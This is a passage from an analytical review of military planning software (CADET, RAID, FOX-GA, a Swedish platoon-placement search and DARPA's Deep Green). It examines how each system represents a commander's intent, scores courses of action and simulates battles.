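Kott and colleagues explain why they did not use stronger methods such as classical planning. Classical planning programs represent the world as a set of facts and search for a chain of actions that turns the present facts into the desired ones. For a brigade with hundreds of tasks, such a model becomes very large and difficult to build. It also doesn't fully handle the scheduling of scarce units.

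SIPE-2, the SRI program mentioned earlier, avoids many of these difficulties, but it did not model enemy reactions. It was also only loosely connected to a scheduler, whereas CADET needed times and routes at every step. The CADET team turned it down and so gave up its well-developed tools for monitoring a plan during execution and repairing it when something went wrong.

A program called the Adversarial Planner reasoned about the enemy more thoroughly than CADET did. It searched for enemy actions that would remove a condition that a friendly action depended on. If an attack needed an intact bridge, for example, it could infer that the enemy might destroy the bridge. But this worked only if someone had recorded the conditions and effects of every action. The program also had no built-in way to schedule resources, and the team doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves if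 they could not follow how the program had produced them.

Game-theoretic methods treat the battle as a game and compute the strategy that best serves each player's objectives. They are the most rigorous way to model an enemy who thinks. Kott and colleagues' main objection was that CADET's plan had to follow the user's strategy, and they saw no easy way to guarantee this with a method that generates its own. If the commander orders the main attack in the north and the program calculates that the south is better, it must either return a plan that contradicts the order or be restricted so heavily that it has little left to decide. They also objected that, although these methods worked for movement and firing, much of a brigade's plan consists of coordination between units, which is hard to express as moves in a game.

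CADET's own designers gave all these reasons, and they supported them with argument rather than by running the rival programs on the same problems. The objection about the user's strategy is still convincing for a planning aid used at this stage, when the commander's staff has already decided what kind of battle it wants to fight.

### Finishing a plan that does not work

Unlike many planning programs, CADET almost never backtracks, which means undoing an earlier choice and trying another when no current choice works. If it cannot meet a constraint, it completes the plan anyway and highlights the fault for the user. Most faults concern timing, and others include too few supplies or an engagement at unfavorable odds.

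Kott and colleagues arrived at this design partly by watching users. An officer would often work around a fault using knowledge of the situation that was not in CADET, or would accept the risk. Either decision was easier with the complete plan in view. A fault also often meant that the course of action itself was flawed, and changing that was the human's job. They add that when both sides are trying their hardest to win, the best plan often lies at the limit of what is possible. A program that automatically changed the plan whenever it violated a limit might discard the one the commander would have chosen.

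This is a sensible way to handle questions of purpose, because only the commander can say whether an objective is worth a shortage of ammunition. But it treats every fault as a flaw in the course of action, and some faults come from CADET's own earlier choices. Suppose either the 1st or the 4th Battalion could seize Sword, but only the 1st could reach a second objective that must fall at the same time. If CADET deals with Sword first and gives it to the 1st Battalion, it will mark the second task as impossible. A program that backtracked could solve the problem by giving Sword to the 4th Battalion and the second objective to the 1st.

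CADET reduces this danger by handling the activities with the tightest timing first, but two activities with equally tight windows can differ in how many units can do them. An officer who sees the highlighted cell must work out whether to change the course of action or just the assignment. That would take a minute in this example, but in a plan with 500 actions, the choice that caused the problem may be many steps away from the highlighted cell.

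Users could limit errors by having the program pause after each batch of about ten new tasks so they could correct its work, but most soon stopped using this feature.

### Where the purpose can still change

The human chooses the course of action, and CADET cannot move the main attack from north to south. But it may influence the plan's purpose, because it adds hundreds of tasks to the original 2 to 20 and expands each task according to the purpose its rules assign to that task.

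CADET's developers found that some tasks needed a stated intent as well as a name. At first, CADET had a bypass criterion, which let a unit break off a fight once the enemy had suffered a certain level of losses. Ground and colleagues found that this did not cover a supporting attack, which aims to help the main effort succeed regardless of how much of the enemy force survives. They therefore let artillery fire to suppress, mask, defeat or destroy, and let a unit "attack to attrit" without trying to eliminate the enemy. The intent changes how long the attack lasts and what both sides lose.

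These labels mostly describe how much harm to do. A supporting attack usually has a different purpose, such as keeping an enemy company away from Sword while another battalion seizes it. If the officer enters this attack as "attack Red-Co-1, intent = attrit", CADET can end it once the company has lost enough vehicles to satisfy the label, even if the rest of the company could still drive to Sword. An officer could prevent this by adding a second task to block the road, but would first have to notice that the label doesn't capture the attack's purpose.

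An intent label can have large effects later in the plan. In the minefield rule, the label determines how densely the mines must lie. The duration is the total number of rounds divided by the howitzers' combined rate of fire. In a hypothetical case, a minefield needs 96 rounds and six howitzers each fire two rounds a minute, so the job takes 8 minutes. If the label requires twice the density, the job takes 192 rounds and 16 minutes. The extra 8 minutes may make the guns late for another task, and the extra rounds may trigger a resupply.

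The rule for an advance depends even more on purpose. According to Kott and colleagues, a unit that meets the enemy while advancing to seize an objective reacts differently from one that is making a feint, a mock attack meant to deceive. The first unit has to get past the enemy, while the second only needs to hold the enemy's attention, which it can do without winning. If an officer enters a feint as an ordinary attack, CADET may plan a real battle there and assign it artillery and supplies that the commander wanted for the main effort.

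Default values can do similar damage even when nobody makes a mistake. A route that favors concealment is sensible for most movements, but it defeats the purpose of a feint, which the enemy is supposed to see. An officer can override a default if he remembers it exists, but the input may contain hundreds of entries with several attributes each, and officers in a hurry will leave most defaults unchanged. The plan then relies on the designers' assumptions for whatever the commander's guidance did not mention.

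The enemy reactions in the rules also affect priorities. In the passage of lines, the rule includes an enemy bombardment, so CADET reserves friendly guns for counter-battery fire, and those guns cannot fire at other targets during that period. A commander who cared most about speed might prefer to accept the shelling and keep every gun on the enemy's front line, but CADET applies the counteraction automatically, without offering the commander that choice.

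The designers' main remedy was to let officers change the rules. Using a point-and-click editor, a user with no programming skills could add or replace activity classes, potentially a majority of them, Kott and colleagues estimate. Ground and colleagues suggest that officers from different nations could store their own doctrine this way. That would also help a staff whose commander had firm views on, say, counter-battery fire. But two staffs with different rules could get different plans from the same sketch, and a new officer would have to find out what a predecessor had changed.

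### From CADET to RAID

Kott moved to DARPA, which in the fall of 2004 started Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a program to predict what a thinking enemy would do, which CADET had left out. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) dates the program to 2004–2008. RAID dealt with much smaller forces than CADET, mainly infantry fighting insurgents in a city, and it ran during the battle.

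*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first version of RAID. The commander supplied priorities and key objectives. RAID then predicted enemy movements for the next 30 minutes and recommended friendly ones, using a game-solving method called Linguistic Geometry, which Kott and colleagues had cited among the game-theoretic approaches they rejected for CADET. A separate component checked for deception.

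In two experiments in 2005, commanders fought simulated battles against human opponents, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts. Both sides could see all the forces on the map, an artificial condition the program planned to drop in its next phase. RAID's predictions of enemy positions were on average about twice as accurate as the staff's. RAID also recognized four of the enemy players' nine feints, while the staff recognized three.

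The battle scores were closer. The commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, short of the usual 95%. The scoring formula combined progress toward the mission with losses on both sides and harm to bystanders, and the experimenters adjusted its weights for each type of mission.

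RAID proposed its own moves, which a commander might well have disagreed with, so the experimenters required commanders to follow its general recommendations and deviate only as needed to carry them out. This made the games a fairer test of the software's advice, but they did not show how much of it commanders would have chosen to follow.

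## Searching for new courses of action

FOX-GA starts earlier in the planning process than CADET, before anyone has drawn a sketch. Hayes and Schlabach (1998), in *FOX-GA*, assume that the staff has received its mission and listed a few likely enemy COAs. The program then generates thousands of friendly COAs, tests each one in simple simulated battles, and displays the best 10 to 20. Officers use their own judgment to choose three to five of these to develop in detail. If they like none, they can change the settings and run the search again.

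"GA" stands for genetic algorithm, a search method modeled loosely on natural selection. The program creates a population of random solutions to a problem and scores each one using a fitness function, which someone has to write so that good solutions get high scores. This can be done without knowing in advance what a good solution looks like. The program makes new solutions by joining parts of two existing ones (crossover) and by making occasional random changes (mutations). The best solutions are kept for the next round, or generation, and the cycle repeats. The method is useful when there are too many possible solutions to check them all, though it may miss the best one.

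### A battlefield with a few crossing points

The Army's training simulations could take several hours to run one battle, far too long for a program that has to test thousands of COAs. Hayes and Schlabach therefore reduced the terrain to the few features that planners normally take from a map, and called the result a maneuver box. The friendly brigade's assembly areas are at one end of the box, and the terrain it wants to capture is at the other. Two to five avenues of approach, which are wide routes for the advancing battalions, run between them.

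Lines of defensible terrain cut across the avenues. Each line connects narrow places that lie roughly side by side, so an enemy who puts obstacles in all of them can block the whole box. Defenders tend to set up on these lines, and most fights happen there, so the program keeps only the points where a line crosses an avenue. For example, three avenues and three lines give nine points, and a unit that has left its assembly area is always at one of them.

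In its simplest form, a COA in this box assigns units to avenues and sets their order. In one published example, a mechanized battalion attacks along the second avenue while the brigade's three other battalions follow one another down the third. Each battalion has a mission, such as "attack" or "follow and support", and a share of the brigade's general resources.

Once the units in a FOX-GA COA set off, rules in the simulator, rather than the COA, determine how each unit responds to the situation it meets. The rules are taken from doctrine. Hayes and Schlabach chose this approach because nobody knows beforehand what will happen in the battle. The same COA can therefore unfold in several ways, depending on the enemy. But the commander's reason for sending a battalion down an avenue is not an input to the rules. A battalion sent to draw the enemy's reserve away from the main attack follows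 the same rules as one sent to capture ground, unless some other setting distinguishes them.

### Thirty-six bits

The genetic algorithm stores each COA as a string of 36 ones and zeros, which encodes ten variables:

- formation of subordinates
- allocation of subordinates
- priority of effort ranking
- severity of prioritization
- degree of control
- sharing of planning time
- bypass criteria
- use of the reserve
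- triggerability of the reserve
- conservation of strength

Some of these variables affect the calculated losses, and the others affect the rules by which units fight and move. A commander might well have given guidance on several of them, such as the bypass criteria, which CADET also used. In FOX-GA the search itself sets these criteria, along with how far the force tries to conserve its strength. None of the ten variables records why a unit is carrying out its task.

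A string of 36 bits has about 69 billion possible values. Hayes and Schlabach estimate that some 20 billion of these are illegal combinations and about 45 billion are valid COAs. Elsewhere in the same paper they give the number of options as several million, without explaining the difference. The size of the search space affects how much the program needs an efficient search method. At FOX-GA's speed of 3,000 COAs a minute on one workstation, checking 45 billion would take more than 28 years, while checking 3 million would take about 17 hours. Both are too long for a staff to wait, but a few more computers could reduce the 17 hours to an acceptable time.

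In each generation, the program pairs every COA with another at random, cuts both strings at the same random point, and swaps the ends. For example, cutting the invented strings 11010010 and 01101101 after the third bit produces the children 11001101 and 01110010. If the first three bits placed the battalions and the last five controlled the reserve, each child would combine one parent's placement with the other's use of the reserve. A cut in the middle of a variable can also give a child a value that neither parent had. The program then applies a mutation rate of 2.5%, where a mutation flips one randomly chosen bit, and checks that each child is a valid COA.

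### Six battles for every option

The scores come from a wargame, which took about 95% of the programming effort. Each COA fights six battles, one against each of six enemy COAs that the developers had written as typical examples. The friendly battalions start in their assembly areas and the enemy on the first two defensible lines. The simulator then repeats three steps:

1. Find every crossing point that has both friendly and enemy units on it.
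2. Work out the losses there from the ratio of the two forces.
3. Apply the combat rules, which tell each unit to stay put or to move one point forward, backward or sideways, and whether to change its mission.

The battle ends when there is no more fighting on any avenue, or after 20 rounds.

Hayes and Schlabach accepted the loss of accuracy and thought a highly accurate simulation would probably have been counterproductive. The program only needed to find options that officers would consider reasonable, and it could test many more of them with a rough model. This is a good argument as long as the model's errors do not favor one kind of plan. If the force ratios exaggerated the benefit of concentrating battalions on one avenue, for example, the search would fill its population with concentrated attacks, and officers might take the number of these plans as evidence that concentrating is better.

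The fixed enemy creates a similar risk. A search through thousands of options can find one that exploits a gap shared by all six enemy scripts. If none of them includes a counterattack down the first avenue, a COA loses no points for leaving that avenue empty and can improve its score by using the spare battalion elsewhere. A human enemy who saw the empty avenue might attack along it.

Later programs let the enemy adapt. Kewley and Embrechts (2002), in *Computational military tactical planning system*, found that their system performed better with two competing genetic algorithms, one evolving friendly plans and the other enemy plans. Schlabach, Hillis and colleagues (2004), in *A coevolutionary approach to course of action generation and visualization*, did something similar for conflicts with more than two sides, evolving COAs for each side in a simulated stability operation whose units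 included terrorists and news media.

### Keeping the options different

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with near-copies of the best solution, but a commander wants options with different advantages and drawbacks. Programmers usually deal with this by niching, which protects distinct groups of solutions from one another. Most niching methods let the algorithm find the groups by itself, but Hayes and Schlabach worried that officers would not see the point of such groups. They defined the niches in advance by the formation of subordinates, meaning how the units are spread over the avenues, so COAs from different niches look different on a map.

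They call the method fixed niching. Whenever two parents produce two children, only two of the four COAs survive. The first is the one with the highest fitness. The second is the fittest of those that belong to a different niche from the first. Here is an invented family:

| COA | Formation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Three battalions in the south | 0.80 |
| Parent B | Two in the north, two in the south | 0.55 |
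| Child C | Three battalions in the south | 0.84 |
| Child D | Three battalions in the south | 0.82 |

A search that selected only by fitness would keep C and D. Fixed niching keeps C and B because the other two are variants of C, even though B has the lowest fitness of the four.

However, the niches separate COAs by only one kind of difference. Army planners also consider two COAs distinct if a different unit makes the main effort. FOX-GA stores the priority of effort in a separate variable, so two COAs with the same formation but different main efforts fall into the same niche, and at most one can survive in any family that contains both. The same applies to two COAs that place the battalions identically but use the reserve in opposite ways.

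### How much of the guidance reached the search

An officer using FOX-GA could enter the permitted risk, the status of the friendly and enemy forces, and the genetic algorithm's population size and number of generations, and could choose between two fitness functions. The developers built in everything else, including the terrain, the forces available and the enemy's six plans. They wrote the program for a single scenario, in which a mechanized infantry brigade attacks a mechanized infantry battalion.

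Of the program's components, the two fitness functions come closest to representing the commander's purpose. The enemy-oriented function measures how far the battle has reduced the enemy's strength relative to the brigade's. The terrain-oriented function combines the damage to the enemy with the amount of terrain gained or lost. Hayes and Schlabach offered a choice between them because commanders care about different results in different situations.

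This covers very little of what an intent statement might contain. Suppose the brigade must take a bridge intact by dawn so that the rest of the division can cross. The officer would presumably choose the terrain-oriented function, which gives credit for ground captured. But neither function, as Hayes and Schlabach describe them, has a term for time, the condition of a bridge or what another unit needs to do next. The mission of the Marine battalion at the river, to defeat the enemy or at least delay him, would not fit them either. Kaste, Bodt and colleagues (2000) write in *Research in Modeling and Simulation for Command and Control*, a report from the Army laboratory that paid for FOX-GA, that a commander's objectives are often impossible to measure, so a program has to use substitutes. They add that constructing reasonable substitutes was part of their own work.

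FOX-GA also averages a COA's six results into one score. For example, if one COA scores 0.9 against five of the enemy COAs and 0 against the sixth, and another scores 0.7 against all six, the first averages 4.5 / 6 = 0.75 and ranks higher. But the commander may have said that the brigade must above all avoid losing to the sixth enemy COA, perhaps because a loss would open the road to the division's supply base.

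Other ways of combining the same results lead to a different choice:

| Rule | First COA | Second COA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Worst result | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average if the sixth enemy COA has a 40% chance and the others 12% each | 0.54 | 0.70 |

A plain average treats the six enemy plans as equally likely, at about 17% each. In this example, the two COAs tie when the chance of the sixth plan is about 22%, since 0.9 × 0.78 is roughly 0.7. An intelligence officer would struggle to tell 17% from 22%, but the ranking depends on that difference. Hayes and Schlabach say that averaging tends to favor robust plans, and it usually will, but it does not protect against a single disaster. The setting for permitted risk might have helped, though they give no formula for its effect on the score.

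Hayes and Schlabach designed the program so that officers would reassess the 10 to 20 COAs on the screen by their own judgment rather than accept the scores. An officer who knew about the supply base could reject the first COA at once. But the search would already have discarded thousands of others. If the second COA had the same formation as the first, the search might well have discarded it generations earlier, and the officer would never know it had existed.

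Kewley and Embrechts let the commander shape the fitness function. The commander enters preferences among possible outcomes of the battle, and the software uses them to build a model that can score any outcome. A commander could in principle rank the loss of the supply road last, provided the simulation tracked that road. When the search ran long enough, its plans performed significantly better on average than those of experienced military experts. The same simulation and preferences probably scored both sets of plans. If so, the search had a large advantage, because it could test and improve its plans in that simulation, while the experts presumably could not.

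This approach takes longer to run. Hill (2001) compares several such planners in the dissertation *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation*, and notes that Kewley's simulation was fairly sophisticated and so took much longer to reach a solution.

### How well the search worked

On a Sun Ultra 1 workstation, FOX-GA evaluated 50 COAs a second, each against six enemy COAs, for a total of 300 battles. Hayes and Schlabach estimate that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one friendly COA against one enemy COA, or 60 to 90 minutes for all six. However, a staff also uses that time to work out supporting tasks, routes and timings, whereas FOX-GA estimates losses and ground gained. The program tended to find good COAs after as few as 50 generations and performed best after 200 to 300.

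To test the genetic algorithm, Hayes and Schlabach built two other search programs that used the same wargame and fitness function. One generated COAs at random. The other combined random generation with hill climbing, which makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that raise its score. The ten best COAs from the random search were far worse than those from the hill-climbing program and the genetic algorithm.

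The comparison with hill climbing was less one-sided. Hill climbing found COAs in 45 niches and FOX-GA in only 23, but within any given niche FOX-GA's COAs were better. Hayes and Schlabach argue that a planner is better off with fewer, better options than with many mediocre ones. The loss of variety may not have mattered much in practice, because 23 niches are enough to fill a screen of 10 to 20 COAs with options that all look different.

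But "better" means a higher score on the program's own fitness function. The genetic algorithm concentrated on niches that scored well on losses and terrain and neglected the rest. A formation that served the commander's purpose in some other way, such as by keeping a road open for another brigade, could easily be in a neglected niche. The experiment was not designed to test whether the score was a good guide to a plan's value, so it shows only that the genetic algorithm was good at maximizing the score.

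### From a rough option to a detailed plan

FOX-GA produces COAs at about the level of detail that CADET takes as input. When developers connected the two for the Command Post of the Future program, FOX-GA supplied the COAs and CADET did the more detailed planning, as Ground and colleagues explain. This division of labor suits the programs' speeds. At about 20 seconds per COA, CADET could expand an officer's five favorites in less than two minutes, but it would need almost 17 hours to expand the 3,000 that FOX-GA evaluates in one minute.

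Ground and colleagues report no results from pairing FOX-GA with CADET, but the designs suggest two difficulties. CADET's rules depend on intent labels such as "attrit", which FOX-GA's ten variables do not include, so an officer would have to add them or the software would have to use defaults. The programs also estimate losses differently, FOX-GA from force ratios on its grid and CADET from its modified version of Dupuy's formula. A COA that FOX-GA ranked first might therefore look mediocre once CADET had worked out the details.

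When FOX-GA supplies the courses of action for CADET, the officer's judgment is limited to choosing one from a list. An officer who sketches a course of action has usually thought about why each battalion is there, but one who picks from a list has to work out a reason for a pattern produced by random cuts and mutations. CADET will turn that pattern into several hundred tasks whether or not the reason makes sense.

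In a project called COATI, the Army Research Laboratory planned to test FOX-GA's options further by running them in ModSAF, a more realistic combat simulation, and analyzing the results. Kaste and colleagues report some concern that plans developed in FOX-GA's abstract wargame might not work in the real world. Setting up a ModSAF scenario normally took a lot of time and labor, so they also wanted to automate the setup.

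They did not think that a better simulation would settle the matter. In their experience, combat simulations can show trends, such as the effect of giving howitzers a longer range, but cannot predict how a particular battle will end. They also suggested comparing a COA directly with the commander's intent, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the plan still worked, and scoring it on something that had played no part in its creation, such as whether the supply units could support it. That last test would be useful for FOX-GA, because the search cannot tune a plan to a measure it never uses. CADET, which tracks fuel and ammunition, could have provided such a measure.

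Work on FOX continued for several years. Hill reports that the Army planned to transfer it to the Communications-Electronics Command, which had also sponsored CADET, for a demonstration called Command Post XXI. *Distributed course-of-action planning using genetic algorithms, XML, and JMS* (Ruda, Burge and colleagues, 2001) describes a version of the planner rebuilt around an open architecture so that developers could extend it to other kinds of scenario. This version still combined a genetic algorithm with an abstract wargame to suggest a small number of COAs.

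### A Swedish system for use during the battle

Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency have applied the same basic method to a battle already under way. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends where a mechanized battalion should send its platoons. In the scenario, set on Rådmansö near the Swedish town of Norrtälje, 16 enemy (red) platoons advance west along several routes. The program selects which of 14 places, called boxes, each friendly (blue) platoon should occupy.

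With 16 distinguishable blue platoons, there are 14^16, or about 2 × 10^18, possible arrangements. The program begins with 256 that a statistical method has spread evenly over the possibilities. It then generates new arrangements in two ways:

- In 40% of cases, it picks an existing arrangement, with better ones more likely to be chosen, and moves one platoon to another box, usually a near one.
- In the other 60%, it uses a genetic algorithm. This nearly always combines two arrangements, choosing each platoon's box from one parent or the other with equal probability, and occasionally moves a single platoon at random.

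The program simulates each new arrangement, adds it to the existing 256, and drops the worst of the 257. For ten blue platoons, the search needs to test only about 4,500 arrangements.

In the simulation, a fight starts whenever opposing platoons meet in a box. Losses come from tables made by the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, and depend on the force ratio and whether each side had time to prepare. A platoon whose strength falls below 30% is out of the battle. After a blue victory, the program tries many random ways to redeploy the surviving platoons and follows the one with the best result. It ignores terrain and weather within the boxes.

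Schubert and colleagues define a good outcome by three aims, in order of priority: few red forces break through, blue losses are low, and red losses are high. They measure strength as combat value, with 1.0 for a full armored battalion. If *R* is the surviving red combat value, the score to minimize is:

*R* + 0.2 × (blue losses) − 0.1 × (red losses)

The three aims are really two. The program counts all surviving red strength as able to break through, so *R* is simply what red had at the start minus what it lost. Schubert and colleagues use this to simplify the formula. With *B* for the surviving blue combat value, and without the constants, it becomes:

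1.1*R* − 0.2*B*

Destroying one unit of red strength is therefore worth losing 5.5 units of blue strength. A commander making a last stand might accept that rate, but one who needs the battalion again the next day probably would not.

The formula also does not enforce the order of priority. In an invented example, one arrangement stops the whole red force but leaves blue with a combat value of only 0.10, and scores −0.02. Another lets through a red force worth 0.05, slightly less than a full-strength tank platoon, but leaves blue with 0.45. It scores 0.055 − 0.09 = −0.035, so the program selects it. In their scenario, Schubert and colleagues interpret any score below zero as a blue victory with the red force halted, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that. If the commander wanted to keep every enemy vehicle out of the town behind the battalion, a strict constraint would express that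 better than a weight.

The search found that seven blue platoons were enough to stop the 16 red ones. In the best arrangement, one infantry platoon delays the enemy in a forward box while five others prepare to fight the decisive battle farther back. The program arrived at this recognizable tactic from the score alone. Unless blue stops them, the red platoons keep to their set routes and timetable regardless of what happens elsewhere, so the Swedish result partly reflects the defender's advantage in knowing exactly where the enemy will go. FOX-GA, by contrast, tested each option against six enemy plans.

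A run for ten platoons averaged 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. At the 30 km/h that the simulation assumes, a platoon could drive 3.8 km in that time, so the answer might be out of date. Schubert and colleagues suggest showing the best arrangement found so far while the search continues. Their tests all started from the beginning of the battle, and they leave open whether partial results could speed up a new search when the situation changes.

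The Swedish program groups similar arrangements after the search and shows the commander the best one from each group. A commander who sees a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and in the worst case might ignore the system altogether. FOX-GA instead maintains variety during the search. The Swedish program measures how similar two arrangements are by combining the share of platoons placed in different boxes with the difference in score. This measure counts a platoon that moves to the next box the same as one that moves to the far end of the map. It can also rate two arrangements as similar even if one covers a bridge that the other leaves open.

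Grouping can't add choices that the search has not found. With ten platoons, many groups contained winning arrangements, but with seven, only two of the 51 groups did. A display of the ten best groups would then show the commander eight in which even the best arrangement loses.

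## Exploring possible futures from a commander's sketch

FOX-GA and the Swedish program simulate thousands of battles to score their options. Deep Green's designers wanted to keep the simulated battles as well as the scores. The software would link the simulated situations into a futures graph. The commander could explore this graph before the operation, and the software would keep comparing it with events once the fighting began.

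The program manager, Col. John Surdu, had served in an infantry brigade headquarters where events often made plans obsolete before anyone could carry them out. In *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, Surdu defines surprise as the point in a battle where a commander has no options. Deep Green was supposed to make such moments rare by having commanders prepare responses in advance and letting them keep planning during the operation.

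DARPA asked for proposals in July 2007. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes much of the solicitation, which gives the system three main components:

- Commander's Associate turns the commander's drawing and speech into a COA. It also shows upcoming decisions and lets the commander try out "what if" questions.
- Blitzkrieg simulates the COAs of all sides and generates possible futures.
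- Crystal Ball controls Blitzkrieg, maintains the futures graph, and updates it with reports from the battle. It also picks out the futures for which the commander should prepare more options.

### From a drawing to a warning

Goldman and colleagues use their river-defense scenario to show how these components would work together. In the scenario, a Marine battalion can either defend three bridges or counterattack across the northern one.

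The commander draws both COAs, and the staff adds several that the enemy might use. Commander's Associate then prompts for clarification of anything unclear. In the defensive COA, a reconnaissance company falls back to the northern bridge while another company takes up positions there. The software needs to be told which company should arrive first and what will keep the second from firing on it. In the counterattack, it needs to be told what the commander means by "as much air support as possible".

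Crystal Ball adds information that the drawing lacks, such as each unit's weapons and fuel and how certain those figures are. It then gives Blitzkrieg one or more starting situations and a time limit.

Blitzkrieg plays the friendly COAs against the enemy ones and branches wherever something important is uncertain, such as whether the fog will lift or whether the enemy has spotted the reconnaissance company. The number of futures grows quickly. The enemy can attack seven combinations of the three bridges, each in a hasty or a deliberate crossing, which makes 14 enemy COAs and 28 pairings with the two friendly ones. Five yes-or-no uncertainties would turn each pairing into 32 futures, for a total of 896.

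The commander searches the graph for points where good and bad outcomes separate. For example, if the counterattack usually fails below a certain number of air sorties, the commander can ask the regiment for a firm answer on how many are available before committing to the counterattack. The commander can also pick a bad future and work backwards through the decisions that led to it.

Suppose the commander chooses the defensive COA. During the battle, Crystal Ball compares reports from the Army's command systems with the graph, revises the likelihood of each future, and removes those that are now very unlikely. The enemy attacks the middle bridge in force, and the company there struggles to hold it. Deep Green warns the commander that a future in which the enemy gets across is becoming more likely. The commander then draws new options, such as moving a company up from the quiet southern bridge,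 committing the reserve tanks, or destroying the middle bridge from the air, and the software explores them.

Surdu says the same function also alerts the commander to look for a way back if a bad outcome starts to displace a particularly good future. Before the program started, he could not say how early such a warning would come. DARPA planned to measure whether it came early enough for a commander and staff to do better with the system than without it.

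Goldman and colleagues consider whether exploring possible futures could paralyze a commander. The enemy at the river is stronger, so it can answer every friendly COA with some countermove that leads to disaster, and Deep Green would presumably find it. They reply that the commander can look for signs that appear before the bad branch and prepare a way to avoid it. That is reasonable if the battalion can see the signs, but in their scenario heavy fog has been hiding the two forces from each other.

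### Futures that differ in ways that matter

A graph of 896 futures is little use if most of them are nearly the same. DARPA therefore wanted "qualitatively different" futures, which Goldman and colleagues explain as different in an interesting way. A full fuel tank and a mostly full one do not count as different unless the mission requires a completely full tank. A mostly full tank and a mostly empty one normally do, but not if no one would ever want to use that unit's fuel.

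This makes the test depend on the commander's purpose. Goldman and colleagues accept that working out which differences affect the outcome will sometimes be too hard, and that the software may then have to use a generic rule, such as whether the balance of forces has reversed. Under that rule, the software would treat two futures with equal losses as alike even if a bridge the commander needs is standing in only one of them.

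Surdu contrasted Blitzkrieg with ordinary combat models, which have to run hundreds or thousands of times before an analyst can sort the results into categories, and which tend toward average outcomes. Blitzkrieg would identify the distinct possible outcomes directly. When two forces meet, one might collapse quickly, one might break off and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might withdraw with heavy losses. Blitzkrieg would then continue the simulation from each outcome.

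In 2008 the defense contractor SAIC published a design for this component, called SimPath. *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, represents a plan as a chain of tasks. Each task has a stopping condition, such as a set time, a line on the map, or enemy fire, and a list of possible next tasks with a probability for each. The commander's plan starts as a single chain, and the simulation adds branches where a unit could take a different road or runs into the enemy. The resulting graph may contain loops, because soldiers sometimes have to clear a building again after the enemy returns. It may also contain "blind alleys", from which no remaining task leads to the goal.

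Simulating every future in detail would take too long, so SAIC planned to use three kinds of model. The most detailed tracks individual tanks and soldiers, the next tracks whole units, and the roughest resembles the board game Risk. The choice depends on how likely a future is and how far ahead it lies, measured against two planning horizons:

| Likelihood of the future | Before the first horizon | Between the horizons | After the second horizon |
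|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Individual vehicles and soldiers | Whole units | Rough model |
| 25–50% | Whole units | Rough model | Rough model |
| Under 25% | Rough model | Rough model | Rough model |

Pratt and colleagues call these percentages notional, and a real system would probably have needed different ones. If the expected outcome has a 75% chance at each branching point, the chance of staying on the planned path falls to 42% after three points and 24% after five. The system would soon use the rough model even for the commander's own plan. Unlikely disasters also get the least effort under this scheme, although Pratt and colleagues say that planners need to consider them. For less likely situations, they proposed a module based on RAID, the earlier program for predicting enemy moves, to represent behavior such as fighters running away or hiding among civilians.

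They also planned to save time by cloning a running simulation at each branching point, so that the events before it are simulated only once. Ten 90-minute battles that are identical for the first hour would take 900 simulated minutes if run separately, but 60 + 10 × 30 = 360 with cloning.

### Value, flexibility and likelihood

Crystal Ball was to rate every future on three measures. Value is the progress toward the commander's intent. Flexibility is the number of branches leading from that future to better ones. Likelihood is the chance of reaching the future from a given starting situation through the COAs people have entered.

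The measures can conflict. An hour into the counterattack, the tanks may have made good progress by crossing the river and getting close to the enemy's flank, but the battalion can no longer easily go back to defending the bridges. Goldman and colleagues hoped that Deep Green would help commanders find versions of the counterattack that kept this option available. They give no rule for trading one measure against another.

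SAIC's design handled value more simply. The commander and staff would mark each task in the graph as desirable, borderline or undesirable, according to how they felt about carrying it out. That leaves the judgment with people who know the operation's purpose, but they would have to mark many tasks in a graph with hundreds of futures. Three categories also can't show how much worse one undesirable future is than another.

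Any mistake in value can also cause a mistake in flexibility, because the software uses value to identify which branches lead to something better. Simply counting those branches can also mislead, since a future with three branches that each save a few vehicles would score higher than one with a single branch that wins the battle.

Likelihood was the most difficult of the three. Goldman and colleagues state that real likelihoods cannot be calculated, because the people using Deep Green will never enter every possible COA, especially for the enemy. An invented example shows the size of the problem. The staff enters three enemy COAs and gives them chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. In the simulations, the enemy captures the middle bridge 40% of the time under the first COA, 10% under the second, and never under the third. The likelihood of losing the bridge is then:

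0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 23%

But the enemy also has amphibious vehicles, and nobody has entered a COA that uses them. Suppose there is really a 25% chance of such an attack, and it would draw away so many defenders that the bridge would fall 80% of the time. The true figure is:

0.75 × 23% + 0.25 × 80% = 37%

The graph would not show the missing 14 percentage points. The figure also depends on how accurate Blitzkrieg and the battle reports are. In the scenario, the commander of the reconnaissance company wrongly believes that the enemy has not detected the company. Deep Green could allow for this by including both possibilities, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one was.

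A rough likelihood may be good enough for a warning. If the estimate for losing the bridge rises from 23% to 50% in ten minutes, the commander should probably look at the bridge, whatever the true numbers are. Using the same estimates to remove futures from the graph is riskier, because if the software wrongly rates a future as very improbable, that future will disappear along with any preparations for it. Goldman and colleagues suggest using how well each attack does in simulation to estimate where the enemy will attack. The software would then rate an attack at a poor crossing as unlikely, even though the enemy might choose it for surprise.

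### Who should think of the options

Surdu said that in Deep Green, humans would generate the options and make the decisions, while the software explored how the options might play out. Much other research, he said, aimed at computers that generate options for humans to choose from.

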